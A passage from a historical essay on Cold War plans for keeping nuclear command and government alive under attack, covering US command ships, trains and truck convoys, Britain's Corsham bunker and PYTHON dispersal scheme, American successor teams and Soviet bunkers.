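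The drills also changed how the White House thought about nuclear war. In 1977 Carter worked through the decisions he would face in an exercise called Ivory Item. According to the staff memorandum of that December, no president had done so before, and officers had spent years writing a thick decision handbook "without a single clue from a President". In *History of the Transformation of Our Strategic Doctrine*, Odom (1980) recalls learning from the review of emergency procedures that a president could probably order a strike, but that after a well-designed Soviet attack he might lose control of both the forces and the federal government indefinitely. In June 1980 Carter signed a directive, PD-58, to preserve the presidency through a nuclear attack, and planners turned to preparing teams of successors.

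### Giving the authority to someone else

If the president might not reach a safe command post, the alternative was predelegation, which meant giving his authority in advance to someone already in one. Report 129 concluded in 1968 that only some form of predelegation could give high assurance that the nuclear forces would receive an order.

According to the history blog Atomic Skies (2012), President Eisenhower's answer to the problem was to authorize the nuclear forces in advance to retaliate. The officials who arrived with Kennedy in 1961 were much warier of this approach. That year the Joint Chiefs again asked for the "explicit retaliatory doctrine" that the Evaluation Group had treated as a fallback. A task force led by General Earle Partridge, a retired air defence commander, went further. It proposed an Emergency Representative of the President, who would assume the president's war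 powers if neither the president nor an eligible successor was available.

Opponents at the Pentagon and the White House thought Partridge's representative would have far more power, for far longer, than ordering a single response required. Running a whole war is not a purely military task, and the proposal raised awkward questions about civilian control. Kennedy's advisers also disliked fixing a response beforehand. A president might willingly approve full retaliation for an all-out attack, but he and his successor would want to keep their choices open in anything smaller.

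Another, more practical objection was that delegation helps only if the delegate is more likely to survive than the president, and it was not obvious that any senior official or commander was. Even a survivor might mistake a broken connection for an attack, as the Evaluation Group had warned in 1960. Many officers apparently assumed that surviving commanders would "do the right thing", but Wainstein and colleagues reply that the commanders lacked the sensors and communications to know what that was.

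The survival objection was weaker once Looking Glass was flying, because a general was always in the air and was much more likely to outlive the first strike than a president in Washington. But that general usually had one star and could not easily tell whether the government had been destroyed or was only out of contact. More senior and better informed officials were more likely to be in Washington with the president, so predelegation meant choosing between someone likely to survive and someone suited to make the decision.

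Its supporters also disagreed about whether to announce it. The Joint Chiefs thought at one point that the Soviet Union should know, because it would then gain nothing by killing the president. Others thought uncertainty was enough, because a careful enemy would have to assume that such an arrangement existed. Wainstein and colleagues found no record that any president of the 1960s approved or rejected the proposals. They add that if one had quietly given such instructions, "it was one of the best-kept secrets in government". A president could also cancel standing orders at any time, or issue them by telephone in the middle of a crisis.

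### After the Carter years

President Reagan's 1983 budget included more than $14 billion for command, control and communications, and Burr reports that Reagan privately gave the subject the highest priority in his strategic programme. The results of this spending are hard to judge. The Los Angeles Times' *Panic at the Pentagon* described a study by Bruce Blair, an analyst working for Congress in the mid-1980s, which apparently still found the command network dangerously vulnerable to an attack on the leadership.

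The American studies may also have overstated Soviet capabilities. Burr notes that little is known about Soviet targeting plans, and that Soviet submarines in the Atlantic were vulnerable to American anti-submarine forces. The six-minute attack in Report 129 required several submarines to reach firing positions off the coast without being detected, or at least without being attacked. This would have been a serious gamble for Soviet leaders, but American planners could not safely assume they would never take it.

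In 1990 the Air Force introduced a presidential transport, the VC-25A, that could do some of the command aircraft's work, which made access easier when the president was already travelling. On 11 September 2001 President George W. Bush stopped at Offutt, where an E-4B was ready for him, but he continued in the VC-25A. The War Zone considers this a mistake because the VC-25A's communications reportedly had serious limits that the E-4B would have avoided.

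By then the aircraft had been renamed the National Airborne Operations Center, and since 1994 it has also supported natural disaster response. Offutt Air Force Base's *An overview of the NAOC and E-4B Nightwatch* describes a small fleet in high demand. Crews now have a full-motion simulator, so they can train when the aircraft are in use.

The Air Force is replacing the E-4B with the Survivable Airborne Operations Center. In April 2024 it awarded the Sierra Nevada Corporation a contract worth about $13 billion to convert Boeing 747-8 airliners. The company began flight tests in August 2025, and the contract runs until 2036. The new aircraft will also need a long runway, so a president in Washington will face much the same journey to reach it.

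## Command ships, trains and truck convoys

The president's command aircraft could fly for less than a day without refuelling and had little room for advisers. A ship, a train or a convoy of trucks could hold more people and operate longer, but all three moved at less than a tenth of the aircraft's speed. Two command ships served the United States in the 1960s, and truck-borne command centres followed later. The Army fitted out a command train, but the Pentagon never included a train in the national system.

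### Admiral Burke's cruiser

In November 1960 Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, proposed using the cruiser Northampton as an emergency command post for the president. The Navy had completed it in 1953 as a command ship for its own commanders, according to ibiblio, an online archive. Under Burke's plan, according to Wainstein and colleagues, the Northampton would cruise on the Chesapeake Bay and take random routes through nearby coastal waters, keeping in touch with the shore by high-frequency radio. The president and his advisers would get there by car, helicopter, speedboat or submarine. If a surprise attack caught them in Washington, the ship could serve as an alternate command post without them.

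The Air Force was highly critical, arguing that enemy submarines, trawlers and armed reconnaissance aircraft could follow the cruiser and attack it. It also warned that the effects of a nuclear attack on Raven Rock might reach the ship's cruising area. Blast would not have reached the bay, more than 60 miles away, but a westerly wind could have carried fallout there. The Air Force had an interest in the outcome, since it submitted its own plan for a presidential command aircraft on 26 January 1961. But its point about surveillance was sound, and by the end of the decade many in the Navy agreed with it.

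In March 1961 the Joint Chiefs approved trials of the ship and the aircraft. The Northampton began its new mission in March 1962, according to The War Zone's *There Were Doomsday Ships Ready To Ride Out Nuclear Armageddon*.

### Two ships, and a third that never served

The Navy regarded the Northampton as a stopgap. According to Shipscribe, a reference site on naval vessels, the second phase of the programme was to convert two small aircraft carriers, the Wright and the Saipan. The Wright joined the Northampton in 1963. The Navy made the Saipan a communications relay ship instead of a command post, renamed it the Arlington and took it out of service in January 1970.

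A 1965 Pentagon assessment, *National Emergency Command Post Afloat (NECPA)*, explains why the system needed at least two ships. A single ship would have left a gap whenever it was in dock for maintenance. The Navy would also have had to keep it ready almost constantly, leaving little time for exercises, experiments, or the many small equipment improvements that put a command post out of action for a while. With two ships, one could always be at sea while the other was in port.

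Each ship could take a presidential party and about 300 supporting staff, far more than any command aircraft. It could operate in a general war for at least two weeks without outside supply, and later in the 1960s the Navy extended this to two months. Wainstein and colleagues rank the ships below Raven Rock for endurance, but by their own figures the order seems to have reversed after this extension, because Raven Rock's occupants could stay sealed in for only about 30 days.

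The Northampton was a poor command post in other respects. Its largest unbroken command space was 2,400 square feet, compared with 12,000 in the design for the Saipan. It had little room for helicopters, although the president would probably arrive in one. Its antennas interfered with each other, especially on voice channels. It had no computers for processing data, no display boards and no way to hold a conference call. The staff could draw on the computers and files at command posts on land, but would have had to work from summaries once an attack destroyed those posts.

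The Northampton also lacked very-low-frequency radio, which can reach submerged submarines. This was a serious gap because Burke's plan relied on high-frequency radio, which bounces signals off an upper layer of the atmosphere that nuclear explosions disturb. Hamre and colleagues warned in 1981 that such explosions could black out high-frequency equipment of 1960s design for hours. The ship might have survived the first strikes but been unable to pass on an order.

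The Navy never finished converting the Saipan into a command post, so the Northampton stayed in a role that planners had meant to be temporary. The two ships differed so much in layout and equipment that each needed its own operating instructions and plans for staying in operation during a war.

### Close enough to reach, or far enough to hide

A president had to reach the ship before the missiles landed. Planners counted on 15 minutes of warning. At the speed they assumed for the flight to Raven Rock, about 100 miles an hour, a helicopter could cover 25 miles in that time. Annapolis, on the nearest part of the bay, is about 30 miles from Washington, an 18-minute flight. A ship 200 miles out in the Atlantic would have been two hours away. McNamara's staff allowed 30 to 60 minutes for the journey in 1963, so even a president who left as soon as the warning came would have been in the air when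 the first warheads fell.

One helicopter could not carry 300 people. The staff could live aboard the ship, but a president who wanted his usual advisers with him would have needed several helicopters. The Pentagon's 1965 assessment suggested keeping enough helicopters on standby and moving the ship closer to the capital. It considered submarines and aircraft the main danger, and said the Navy could reduce it by providing escorts or by keeping the ship in protected waters such as the Chesapeake Bay, where it would be easier to reach and fairly safe from submarines. The assessment estimated that an enemy would still have to use many weapons to be sure of destroying the ship.

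That was true only if the enemy did not know where on the bay the ship was. The Chesapeake covers about 3,400 square nautical miles. If one weapon could destroy the ship from 5 nautical miles away, an attacker would need at least 43 to cover the whole bay. But much of the bay is too shallow for a cruiser, and if the ship had to keep to a single deep channel about 170 nautical miles long, 17 weapons would be enough. If an observer had reported the ship's position half an hour before impact, three would be enough, because the ship could only have moved along the channel. In the open sea, the attacker would need nine.

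Escorts and enclosed waters would have made the ship harder for a submarine to torpedo but would not have hidden it, and a group of warships is easier to notice than one. By the late 1960s, even Navy officers generally thought a slow ship in the Chesapeake was very unlikely to escape surveillance and destruction by a vigilant opponent.

In the History Channel's *Floating White House*, the writer Garrett Graff explains that planners thought the weak Soviet navy had almost no chance of finding the ships in the open Atlantic, until satellites made them easy to track. Wainstein and colleagues attribute the ships' retirement mainly to their slow speed and their station close to Washington, and do not mention satellites. Under either explanation, moving out to sea would not have solved the problem, because the president could not have reached the ship in a surprise attack. He would have had to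 board days before a war, and presidents did not leave Washington in a crisis.

One ship left service in 1969 and the other in 1970. Budget pressure probably affected the timing. At the end of 1969 the Pentagon put Raven Rock on standby to save money, and budget cuts also ended the continuous flights of the Pacific commander's command aircraft. The Navy sold both ships for scrap in 1980.

### The train

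The Weapons Systems Evaluation Group's 1960 study favoured a ship or a train as the mobile command post. The Army fitted out a train for the purpose, and a study group set up by the Joint Chiefs considered it alongside the cruiser and the aircraft. On 9 February 1961 the group found all three practicable enough to deserve further work. Six weeks later the Joint Chiefs approved trials of only the ship and the aircraft. Wainstein and colleagues do not say why the Joint Chiefs left out the train, or describe its equipment or staff.

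SAC asked for a train of its own that December, to use until its deep bunker was ready. Berger records the request but no reply. McNamara's national command system of February 1962 included ships and aircraft but no train. In May 1963 he stopped work on SAC's bunker, which removed the original reason for the train. By then SAC had its fleet of command aircraft, so it had less need for a temporary post on the ground.

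The lack of interest may be partly because an attacker would need relatively few weapons to destroy a train, even hours after losing sight of it. Suppose a train travels at 40 knots, or about 46 miles an hour, and a weapon can destroy it from 5 nautical miles away. Half an hour after the last sighting, the train could be anywhere along 40 nautical miles of track, which four weapons would cover. After six hours, it could be anywhere along 480 nautical miles, and the attacker would need 48 weapons, a small fraction of the number needed for a ship at sea. Junctions would help the train by giving it more possible routes, but an explosion that brought down a bridge could leave it stuck in a place the attacker could work out from a map.

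A train also had no obvious advantage for the president. It could hold more people than an aircraft, but he would still have had to travel to it, and it would have started on one of the few rail lines out of a city that the Soviet Union was certain to attack.

### Command centres on trucks

Planners became more interested in trucks once they began to expect a nuclear war that lasted for weeks. Hamre and colleagues wrote that by 1981 Soviet missiles had become so accurate that almost no fixed installation was likely to survive a direct attack. Command aircraft could not operate for long after losing their bases, so the study offered Congress an option based on command posts and radio equipment in trucks.

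Some of the trucks would always be on the road, moving at random and in secret, and more would join them in a crisis. They would support the command aircraft at the start of a war and gradually take over as the aircraft had to land. Judging from the cost tables, the truck-borne command posts would have added about $580 million over ten years, including operating costs. That was well below the cost of two more Boeing 747 command aircraft, but the trucks would have been less capable, because a command post that has to stay small and hidden can't carry the equipment needed to direct a complicated war.

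The Pentagon had already started to make one part of the warning system mobile. Its early-warning satellites sent their data to fixed ground stations, which an enemy could easily find, so the Pentagon was developing vans with enough processing equipment to keep a minimum service going if an attack destroyed those stations.

SAC's headquarters base at Offutt had a mobile unit, the 55th Mobile Command and Control Squadron, which later served U.S. Strategic Command. In *Command, control squadron inactivates at Offutt AFB*, an official account of the unit's closure in 2006, Severns credits it with 28 years of service. It therefore began in about 1978, three years before Hamre and colleagues described truck-borne command posts as something Congress might choose to buy. The early unit was probably much more modest than what they had in mind. General Robert Kehler, the deputy head of Strategic Command,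 recalled at the closing ceremony that it had begun with "some vans with some radio gear".

By the late 1990s the squadron operated the Mobile Consolidated Command Center, a convoy that could leave Offutt at short notice and set up an independent command post far from likely targets. Its communications equipment included terminals for Milstar, a military satellite network built to resist jamming. Its staff came from all the armed services. Secrecy was its main protection, so it often left after dark to keep the thousands of other people on the base from knowing it had gone.

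Leaving early mattered at least as much as leaving secretly, because Offutt was among the most obvious targets in the country. At 40 knots, a truck travels 10 nautical miles in 15 minutes. If the crew spent more than seven and a half of those minutes getting through the gate, the truck would still be within 5 nautical miles of the base when an intercontinental missile arrived. A submarine-launched missile would have allowed even less time. Unlike Looking Glass, which was always in the air until 1990, the convoy could count on surviving only if someone had ordered it out before the attack.

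A second unit worked from F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming, the headquarters of a missile field. According to Hoffmann (2017), in *For cyber specialists, the battlefield has evolved*, it began in 2000 as the 4th Command and Control Squadron and passed to the Wyoming Air National Guard two years later as the 153rd; in 2017 it had 200 people from 29 specialities and more than $500 million in equipment. The vehicles that moved this equipment included semitrailers, as a photograph published by DVIDS (2017), the American military's media service, shows.

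The technicians who kept the computers, telephones and satellite links running also had to be licensed to drive several kinds of military vehicle. Joshua Moore, who had been with the squadron since it began, said a new recruit needed at least 24 months to learn the work. Such a crew would be hard to replace in a war, when the nearest trained substitutes might be dead or several states away.

Neither Severns nor Hoffmann says how long a convoy took to set up. Setup time matters because a command post that can work fully only when parked loses working time whenever its crew packs, drives and unpacks. Moving often makes it harder to hit. While it is parked, the area an enemy would have to search stops growing, and an enemy who finds it has a fixed, unprotected target. Satellite terminals help a little by letting the convoy work from almost any open ground, although an enemy could also attack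 the satellites.

Roads limit a convoy too. Semitrailers need firm surfaces and bridges that can bear their weight, and refugees or wreckage could block both. Fallout would be a greater danger to crews on the ground than to those in an aircraft, which can fly around it. Fuel limits a convoy less than it limits an aircraft, because parked trucks burn it only to run their generators. The Wyoming squadron could provide fuel, ration packs and drinking water to local emergency services, so it evidently had some to spare for a time.

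At the closing ceremony in 2006, the Offutt squadron's last commander attributed the end of its convoy to new technology and changing world conditions. The Wyoming squadron continued operating, and Offutt kept some mobile command work. A photograph in Offutt Air Force Base's *Command post serves as nerve center of Offutt* shows a technician there setting up a satellite terminal in June 2017 to test communications for "mobile nuclear command and control".

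### Surface vehicles and aircraft compared

The table applies the barrage formula to all four kinds of mobile command post, using a lethal radius of 5 nautical miles. The speeds are illustrative. The speed for trucks is lower than their road speed because roads rarely run straight. A dash means the accounts give no figure.

| Command post | Speed (knots) | Endurance without resupply | Staff | Weapons needed 30 minutes after last sighting | Weapons needed 6 hours after last sighting |
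|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| President's EC-135 | 450 | 15 to 20 hours in flight | A small team | 2,025 | about 290,000 |
| Command ship, open sea | 30 | 2 weeks, later 2 months | about 300 | 9 | 1,296 |
| Train, single line | 40 | – | – | 4 | 48 |
| Truck convoy | 30 | – | up to 200 in the whole squadron | 9 | 1,296 |

In the first half hour, only the aircraft is safe from a barrage. After six hours, the ship and the trucks are also very hard to hit, unless the enemy has seen them again. They differ most in how likely they are to be seen. A large warship cannot hide on open water, and the United States had only two of these. A train is always on a line that the enemy has mapped. Trucks can park in a wood or a warehouse, and from a distance they look much like other heavy vehicles, although a guarded convoy with satellite dishes would attract attention close up.

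Trucks were no better than ships at getting a president out of Washington in 15 minutes. They suited people who could leave early without disrupting the government, such as a general with a small staff or, in later plans, officials who would support a successor to the president. Such a group could move to the countryside before the first missile was launched and still be working when the last command aircraft had nowhere left to land.

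## Britain's PYTHON plan and the American successor teams

Britain finished a large bunker for its wartime government in 1962, but by 1965 planners were preparing to stop relying on it. The replacement plan, codenamed PYTHON, took effect in May 1968. Small groups of ministers and officials would have hidden in different parts of the country, each intended to be able to act as the government if the others died. In the 1980s the United States rehearsed a similar scheme, with teams that travelled by truck convoy and aircraft.

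### A bunker for 4,000 people

The bunker was in an underground stone quarry at Corsham, in the west of England. The quarry had housed an aircraft engine factory during the Second World War. Officials changed the bunker's codename every few years, calling it Burlington from 1961 and Turnstile from 1963. The fullest account is Subterranea Britannica's *Struggle for Survival*, a history by Steve Fox that draws on declassified files.

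Until the mid-1950s, ministers expected to run a war from reinforced basements in London. A secret committee then studied the effects of the hydrogen bomb and concluded, according to Subterranea Britannica's *Where Did The Government Go*, that ten 10-megaton bombs on British cities would make normal government impossible for months, possibly years. Prime Minister Anthony Eden approved the Corsham project in September 1955.

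Builders put a blast wall around an area 2,300 feet long and 900 feet wide, about 90 feet below ground, and divided the space into some 800 rooms. The 1962 staffing plan called for 3,780 people, of whom only 211 would have served the War Cabinet directly and 1,219 would have run the communications. The site had its own generators and water, and its 120,000 ration packs would have fed 4,000 people for 30 days.

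In 1961 the Cabinet Secretary, Britain's most senior civil servant, told departments that the government's main task in a crisis would be to avoid war, so its leaders had to stay in London. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan then designated Corsham as the seat of government after an attack and as the alternative to London for authorising nuclear retaliation. Most of the staff would go ahead by train and army lorry. The prime minister and 24 others would follow by helicopter at the last moment, if missiles left them time. Ten more ministers, led by the deputy prime minister, would already be at Corsham in case the prime minister's party did not arrive.

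### Why Corsham seemed unlikely to survive

The blast wall and entrances could withstand 80 psi, slightly more than the White House basement shelter. By the early 1960s planners expected 3-megaton warheads, which would overcome this protection from up to a mile away. They put the chance of destruction at 99 percent if the missile's CEP was half a mile. The formula for a single missile gives 94 percent, so they may have assumed a slightly larger lethal radius.

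The bunker's communications were even easier to destroy. Most of its cables ran through a neighbouring Royal Air Force centre, which the same warhead could put out of action by exploding 3.5 miles away. A missile with a CEP as large as 3.5 miles would therefore have had a 50 per cent chance of cutting most of Corsham's links.

Lieutenant Colonel Julian Paget, one of the lead planners, doubted that those links would last even if every warhead missed. Thin Pinstriped Line's *The Art of Officialdom After the Apocalypse (Part 2)* (2021), a blog post based on government files, describes his September 1963 memo. He expected Corsham to lose most of its communications within 24 hours of a nuclear attack, because the neighbouring centre had no fallout protection or drinkable water. The War Office, which ran the army, was reluctant to pay for improvements, and the planners could not easily tell it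 why they mattered, which Paget called an "Alice in Wonderland outlook".

Corsham's best protection was that the Soviet Union might not know about it. But in January 1961 the site's security officer counted 562 people who knew its location and purpose, although Thin Pinstriped Line puts the number at under 200. Early in 1963 the domestic security service MI5 followed a Soviet naval attaché to Corsham. The historian Peter Hennessy recounts in *Catch-up history and the Cold War*, a lecture on his research into the files, that when Macmillan's private secretary warned him the Soviet Union might have discovered the bunker, Macmillan replied gloomily that the Soviets would find whichever hole the British went to.

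Even if the bunker stayed secret until war began, the Chiefs of Staff expected its heavy signals traffic to reveal it after an attack. The Herald, a Scottish newspaper, adds that the Cuban missile crisis showed that occupying Corsham during a crisis that ended peacefully would give away the site for good.

Secrecy also made the bunker slower to open. To disguise its purpose, officials kept most of the telephones and teleprinters in storage. Engineers would have needed about three days to get 80 percent of the communications working, and up to three weeks to finish. This delay was acceptable when planners expected at least a week's warning of war, but in 1965 a government review reduced the expected warning to two or three days.

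### Smaller and smaller reserves

Planners had wanted a second headquarters since 1955. They chose tunnels at Drakelow, near Kidderminster, but spent nothing preparing them while Corsham was unfinished. As money and ministers ran short, they made the reserve headquarters smaller. In 1962 they also considered a plan called TACK, which would have placed four tiny groups in the bunkers intended as regional capitals.

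| Plan | Date | Groups | People in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drakelow, first version | 1955 | 1 | about 1,500 |
| Drakelow, reduced version | 1961 | 1 | 300 |
| Drakelow, final version | 1962 | 1 | about 100 |
| TACK | 1962 | 4 | 28 |
| PYTHON, early version | about 1965 | up to 8 | 80 to 150 |

A TACK group would have had two ministers, one of them a "Deputy Reserve Prime Minister", with six military staff and a few civilian officials and advisers. The regional bunkers had no room for even a group this small, and the Soviet Union already knew the bunkers' locations. In 1964 Corsham still had no reserve.

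Officials considered building a new bunker that could survive any attack, but decided it was impractical. A cheaper proposal from 1963, which became PYTHON, was to scatter small groups around the country. Those that survived would join up to form a new government.

### The PYTHON groups

In the early version, Subterranea Britannica reports, a senior minister would act as prime minister in each group. A second minister would handle defence and foreign affairs, and a third would handle matters at home. Thin Pinstriped Line's *Planning For the End* suggests four to six groups of 100 to 250 people. The Herald, which in 2017 reported on files that the researcher Mike Kenner had obtained, names five destinations:

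- the naval air station at Culdrose, in Cornwall;
- HMS Osprey, a naval base at Portland, on the south coast;
- the university at Aberystwyth, in Wales;
- Taymouth Castle, in the Scottish county of Perthshire;
- a ship, either the royal yacht Britannia or the naval support ship Engadine, which would collect its group from Loch Torridon or Oban on the west coast of Scotland.

Five is probably the best figure for 1968, and the eight in Fox's history may come from an earlier draft.

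The groups' job would be limited to controlling the armed forces, dealing with foreign governments, directing shipping, ports and air transport, and coordinating the ministers governing each region. The senior surviving group would also control any remaining nuclear weapons.

Six support groups would hide separately. Some belonged to a supply agency that would find food and oil for the survivors, and one official wrote that without such a group Britain "would cease to exist as a country". Officials quietly assessed experts from the food trade for these groups, and judged Lord Sainsbury "too old and gentle" to take charge of meat. One of these groups, with about 130 people, would board a car ferry in Scotland. The government had ordered three ferries in 1964 with airtight doors, decontamination showers and sprinklers to wash off fallout.

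The ferry group would have travelled from London to an airfield in Oxfordshire, flown to Inverness, taken a train to the coast and boarded the ship. Nobody could have made that journey after a radar warning, so PYTHON depended on someone ordering the groups out days before an attack. The civil servants would have learned of their role only then, from a letter assigning them to "special duties outside London".

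Once in place, the groups would have kept radio silence until the attack was over, according to Thin Pinstriped Line. They would then have used an army radio network called CONRAD. Each surviving station would call on an agreed frequency until it reached one of three "gateway" stations, which would connect it to the rest. If the gateways failed, the surviving groups might have been unable to find one another.

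The army was also short of people to run its radios. In 1967 the commander of land forces in Britain complained that the army's signals units were "totally inadequate" for directing the nearly 100,000 troops who were to help the civil authorities after an attack.

After about 30 days, the surviving groups were to gather at Corsham, or elsewhere if an attack had destroyed it. Later planners assumed that at least two groups, with eight ministers between them, would get there.

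### Secrecy instead of concrete

None of the accounts mentions strong protection against blast at the five destinations. Suppose 7 in 10 missiles work, and each working missile destroys the destination it is aimed at. An attacker who knew all five locations would need 17 missiles for a 90 percent chance of destroying every group. He would need 3 missiles with a CEP of half a mile for the same chance against Corsham.

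Dispersal alone would have raised the number of missiles needed for the attack nearly sixfold, to 17, at little cost to Britain. The Soviet Union could easily have spared that many, since British planners around 1960 expected some 150 hydrogen bombs to fall on the country. The groups' main protection was that the attacker did not know where to aim. An official memorandum of 1968 accordingly described the dispersal plans as "among the most vital of Britain's state secrets".

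A dispersed system could lose its secrecy quickly, as had already happened with the regional bunkers. In 1963 a group of anti-nuclear protesters, the Spies for Peace, broke into one at Warren Row, west of London, and distributed thousands of copies of a pamphlet giving the general locations of the whole network. Intelligence officials warned that the Soviet Union might target the bunkers as a result. This was one reason the government stopped planning to occupy them as regional capitals before an attack, although saving money mattered more.

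A leak about PYTHON could have done the same damage, but changing the destinations would have been much cheaper than digging new bunkers. Hennessy says the royal yacht would also have moved from one Scottish sea loch to another at night, with the mountains hiding it from radar.

Secrecy also meant that the government could not practise the plan without risking exposure. Thin Pinstriped Line argues that the first full test would have come during a real war, with people who had never worked together. Cabinet exercises continued, and in 1968 officials played ministers in an imaginary slide towards nuclear war. This could test how a government would decide to go to war, but not whether a minister at Aberystwyth could afterwards contact a colleague in Cornwall.

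### Was Corsham a decoy?

The Herald reports that the government kept Corsham in working order partly to make people believe it was still the main wartime headquarters. Many officials who worked on war planning did not know about PYTHON. The 1963 proposal supports the Herald's account, because it recommended keeping Corsham both as a meeting place and as a cover story for the new plan. *U.K. Central Government War HQ*, a page on the website Ringbell, adds that in 1968 the bunker still had telephone and teleprinter links to military communications centres.

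The files are less clear about whether Britain wanted to draw Soviet warheads to Corsham. The government halved the food stocks there in 1968, and workers later dumped surplus equipment in unused areas and left it to rot. Satellites could not have detected any of this, so it does not rule out a deception. But a successful decoy would have drawn an attack on the place where the groups were supposed to meet. The safest conclusion is that Corsham served as a cover story inside Whitehall, while the idea that Britain also meant it as a target for Soviet missiles is an inference.

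The claim that the War Cabinet would have stayed in London and died there is also an inference. Thin Pinstriped Line bases it on the released files, which contain no plan to evacuate the Cabinet. However, Hennessy found that the government still planned in June 1966 to fly Prime Minister Harold Wilson and his senior advisers to Corsham by helicopter. The government may have dropped that plan when PYTHON took effect, or it may still be keeping the replacement secret.

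Humphrey notes in *The Art of Officialdom After the Apocalypse (Part 1)* that many of the relevant files remain closed. The Cabinet Office explained in 2009 that the 1968 plans "bear similarities to plans that are still current". Britain's preparations have changed, however. Mason writes in *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State* that in 2004 the country stopped maintaining its War Book, the set of manuals on how each department should move to a war footing.

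### The American teams

President Reagan's administration expanded the successor teams planned under Carter into a large secret programme. The journalist James Mann described it in his 2004 Atlantic article, "The Armageddon Plan".

Three teams would leave Washington for separate places when an attack seemed imminent. Each had 40 to 60 officials, a member of the cabinet who could become president, and an experienced manager to act as his chief of staff. Dick Cheney, then a congressman, and Donald Rumsfeld, then a business executive, led teams. If the Soviet Union found and destroyed one team, the next would take over.

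The teams practised regularly, usually leaving Andrews Air Force Base in the middle of the night for an old military base or a bunker. Lead-lined trucks carried their communications equipment. The organisers changed the destinations for each exercise and sometimes sent decoy convoys to mislead Soviet satellites. A team would work for three or four days and then hand over to another, as if the first were about to come under attack. In one exercise, a team stayed in the air for three days aboard the president's 747 command aircraft, refuelling in flight.

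These exercises gave the Americans practice in moving and handing over command, which PYTHON lacked. They also showed many more people how the system worked. Changing the destinations limited the damage from a leak, since an enemy who discovered last year's site would not necessarily know the next one.

The programme had its own agency, the National Program Office, and spent hundreds of millions of dollars a year, much of it on communications. Its existence became public in 1991, when CNN reported allegations of waste and faulty equipment.

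Most cabinet members had no experience of military command. The secretaries of agriculture and commerce both took part in exercises, largely because they were available. A cabinet member who became president would have depended heavily on his chief of staff, who was unelected and outside the line of succession.

### Which survivor is in charge

Both countries had to decide who would be in charge if several groups survived. In Britain, ministers would have been ranked in what officials called a "batting order", and the highest-ranking survivor would have become prime minister. But survivors might not know whether a silent group was dead, cut off, or still hiding as instructed. The third minister on the list could take over, give orders to the nuclear forces, and then hear from the second. The second minister would govern from then on, but could not undo an order that the forces had already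 carried out.

The Queen could also have settled the question, because only she could appoint a prime minister. Hennessy says planners kept her away from Corsham so that a single attack could not kill both her and the head of her government. By his account, she would have been on the royal yacht with the Home Secretary, Prince Philip and her private secretary, and together they could have made a lawful appointment. Fox's history suggests she would have gone to a country house instead. If she and a PYTHON group had both been on the yacht, one attack could have killed the monarch and a possible prime minister.

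American law contained a different source of conflict. Under the succession act of 1947, the Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate come before the cabinet in the line of succession. If both seemed to be dead and a cabinet secretary became acting president, either could replace him if found alive, but a more senior cabinet secretary could not. According to Mann, Reagan's programme allowed for setting aside the legal order of succession in some circumstances, and its planners decided it would be easier to govern without reassembling Congress. A surviving Speaker could then have had the better legal claim to the presidency while a cabinet secretary had the staff and communications equipment.

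The teams also discussed how an unfamiliar president could prove that he was in charge. One idea was for him to order an American submarine to surface, which would show allies and the Soviet Union that the armed forces obeyed him. This would not have proved his legal right to the office, and it would have depended on the radio link to the submarines, one of the weakest in the system.

A hidden PYTHON group had to broadcast to be recognised as the government, but broadcasting could reveal its position to an enemy who still had missiles. While it stayed silent, real power would rest with the regional commissioners, the ministers in charge of each part of Britain. Officials had drafted royal warrants giving the commissioners almost absolute authority, subject only to orders from central government. After weeks of governing alone, a commissioner might have been slow to obey a prime minister he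 had never heard of, speaking over an army radio from an undisclosed location.

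## The Soviet Union's deep bunkers and mobile posts

The Soviet Union relied on a great many large bunkers, while neither Britain nor the United States ended up relying mainly on one. By American estimates, it built hundreds of fixed command posts from the 1950s onwards, and it kept building after American missiles had become accurate enough to threaten most of them. It also had command aircraft and trains, but treated them as a supplement. The Soviet case complicates the view that mobility is simply better than hardening.

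The fullest American account is the CIA's *Soviet Wartime Management* (1983), a secret study that several agencies prepared. It draws on satellite photographs and on people who had worked inside the Soviet system, including émigrés who had designed shelters. Its numbers are estimates, and they are hard to check because few Soviet records are public.

### A command post for every ministry

The CIA counted about 179,000 officials whom the Soviet Union would need to run the country during and after a nuclear war. They included 17,000 national leaders and 60,000 full-time civil defence staff. Its analysts assumed that every important organisation had at least one command post outside the cities, and possibly two.

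| Level | Posts if each organisation had one | Posts if each had two |
|---|---|---|
| Top national command | 8 | 16 |
| Parts of the Ministry of Defence | 35 | 70 |
| National ministries | 100 | 200 |
| Military districts | 32 | 64 |
| Railways, power and other regional services | 95 | 190 |
| Republics | 403 | 806 |
| Oblasts (provinces) | 148 | 296 |
| Total | 821 | 1,642 |

Building these posts in the United States would have cost between $28 billion and $56 billion at 1981 prices, excluding the communications networks and the shelters inside cities. Adjusted for inflation, even the lower figure is about thirty times the cost of the larger bunker that McNamara considered for Washington.

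Soviet planners needed so many posts because they expected wartime leaders to run the country as well as order retaliation. The state ran the whole economy, so leaders had to keep the railways moving, ration grain and restart the power stations, while the republics had to stop their nationalities from breaking away. The Communist Party also kept its own officials beside the government's at every level, which added to the number who needed shelter and left too many to carry by aircraft. Katsky (2014) quotes another declassified American study, which ranked the aims of Soviet civil defence as protecting the leadership first, essential workers second and everyone else third.

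Building many shelters also increased the number of warheads an attacker needed. In 1960 the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group had rejected hardening only for a small number of fixed centres. American analysts put the strongest Soviet leadership shelters at around 1,000 psi. The formulas used for the Evaluation Group's table give a 335-kiloton Minuteman III warhead with a CEP of 0.12 nautical miles about a 75 percent chance of destroying such a shelter, provided the missile worked. If 3 missiles in 10 failed, an attacker would need four warheads for a 90 percent chance of destroying it, and two for a much weaker site.

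Attacking 821 posts with two to four warheads each would have required about 1,640 to 3,280 warheads. The American land-based missile force carried about 2,100 in 1983, and its targets also included about 1,400 Soviet missile silos.

The top national command was much more exposed because it had only 8 to 16 posts. At four warheads per post, 64 warheads would have covered all of them. The people who could order a nuclear strike therefore still depended on a few fixed centres, which were vulnerable unless they had further protection.

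*The Effects of Nuclear War*, a study for Congress, reports a CIA finding that hardened posts probably had room for virtually all the leaders. Preparations for ordinary citizens were often poor, and the study lists bureaucratic problems and public apathy among the civil defence programme's difficulties. In 1988 an accidental alarm sent hundreds of thousands of people in the city of Perm running for shelter. According to Time's *Moscow's Secret Plans*, many found the shelters locked, flooded or full of mosquitoes.

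### The deep complexes near Moscow

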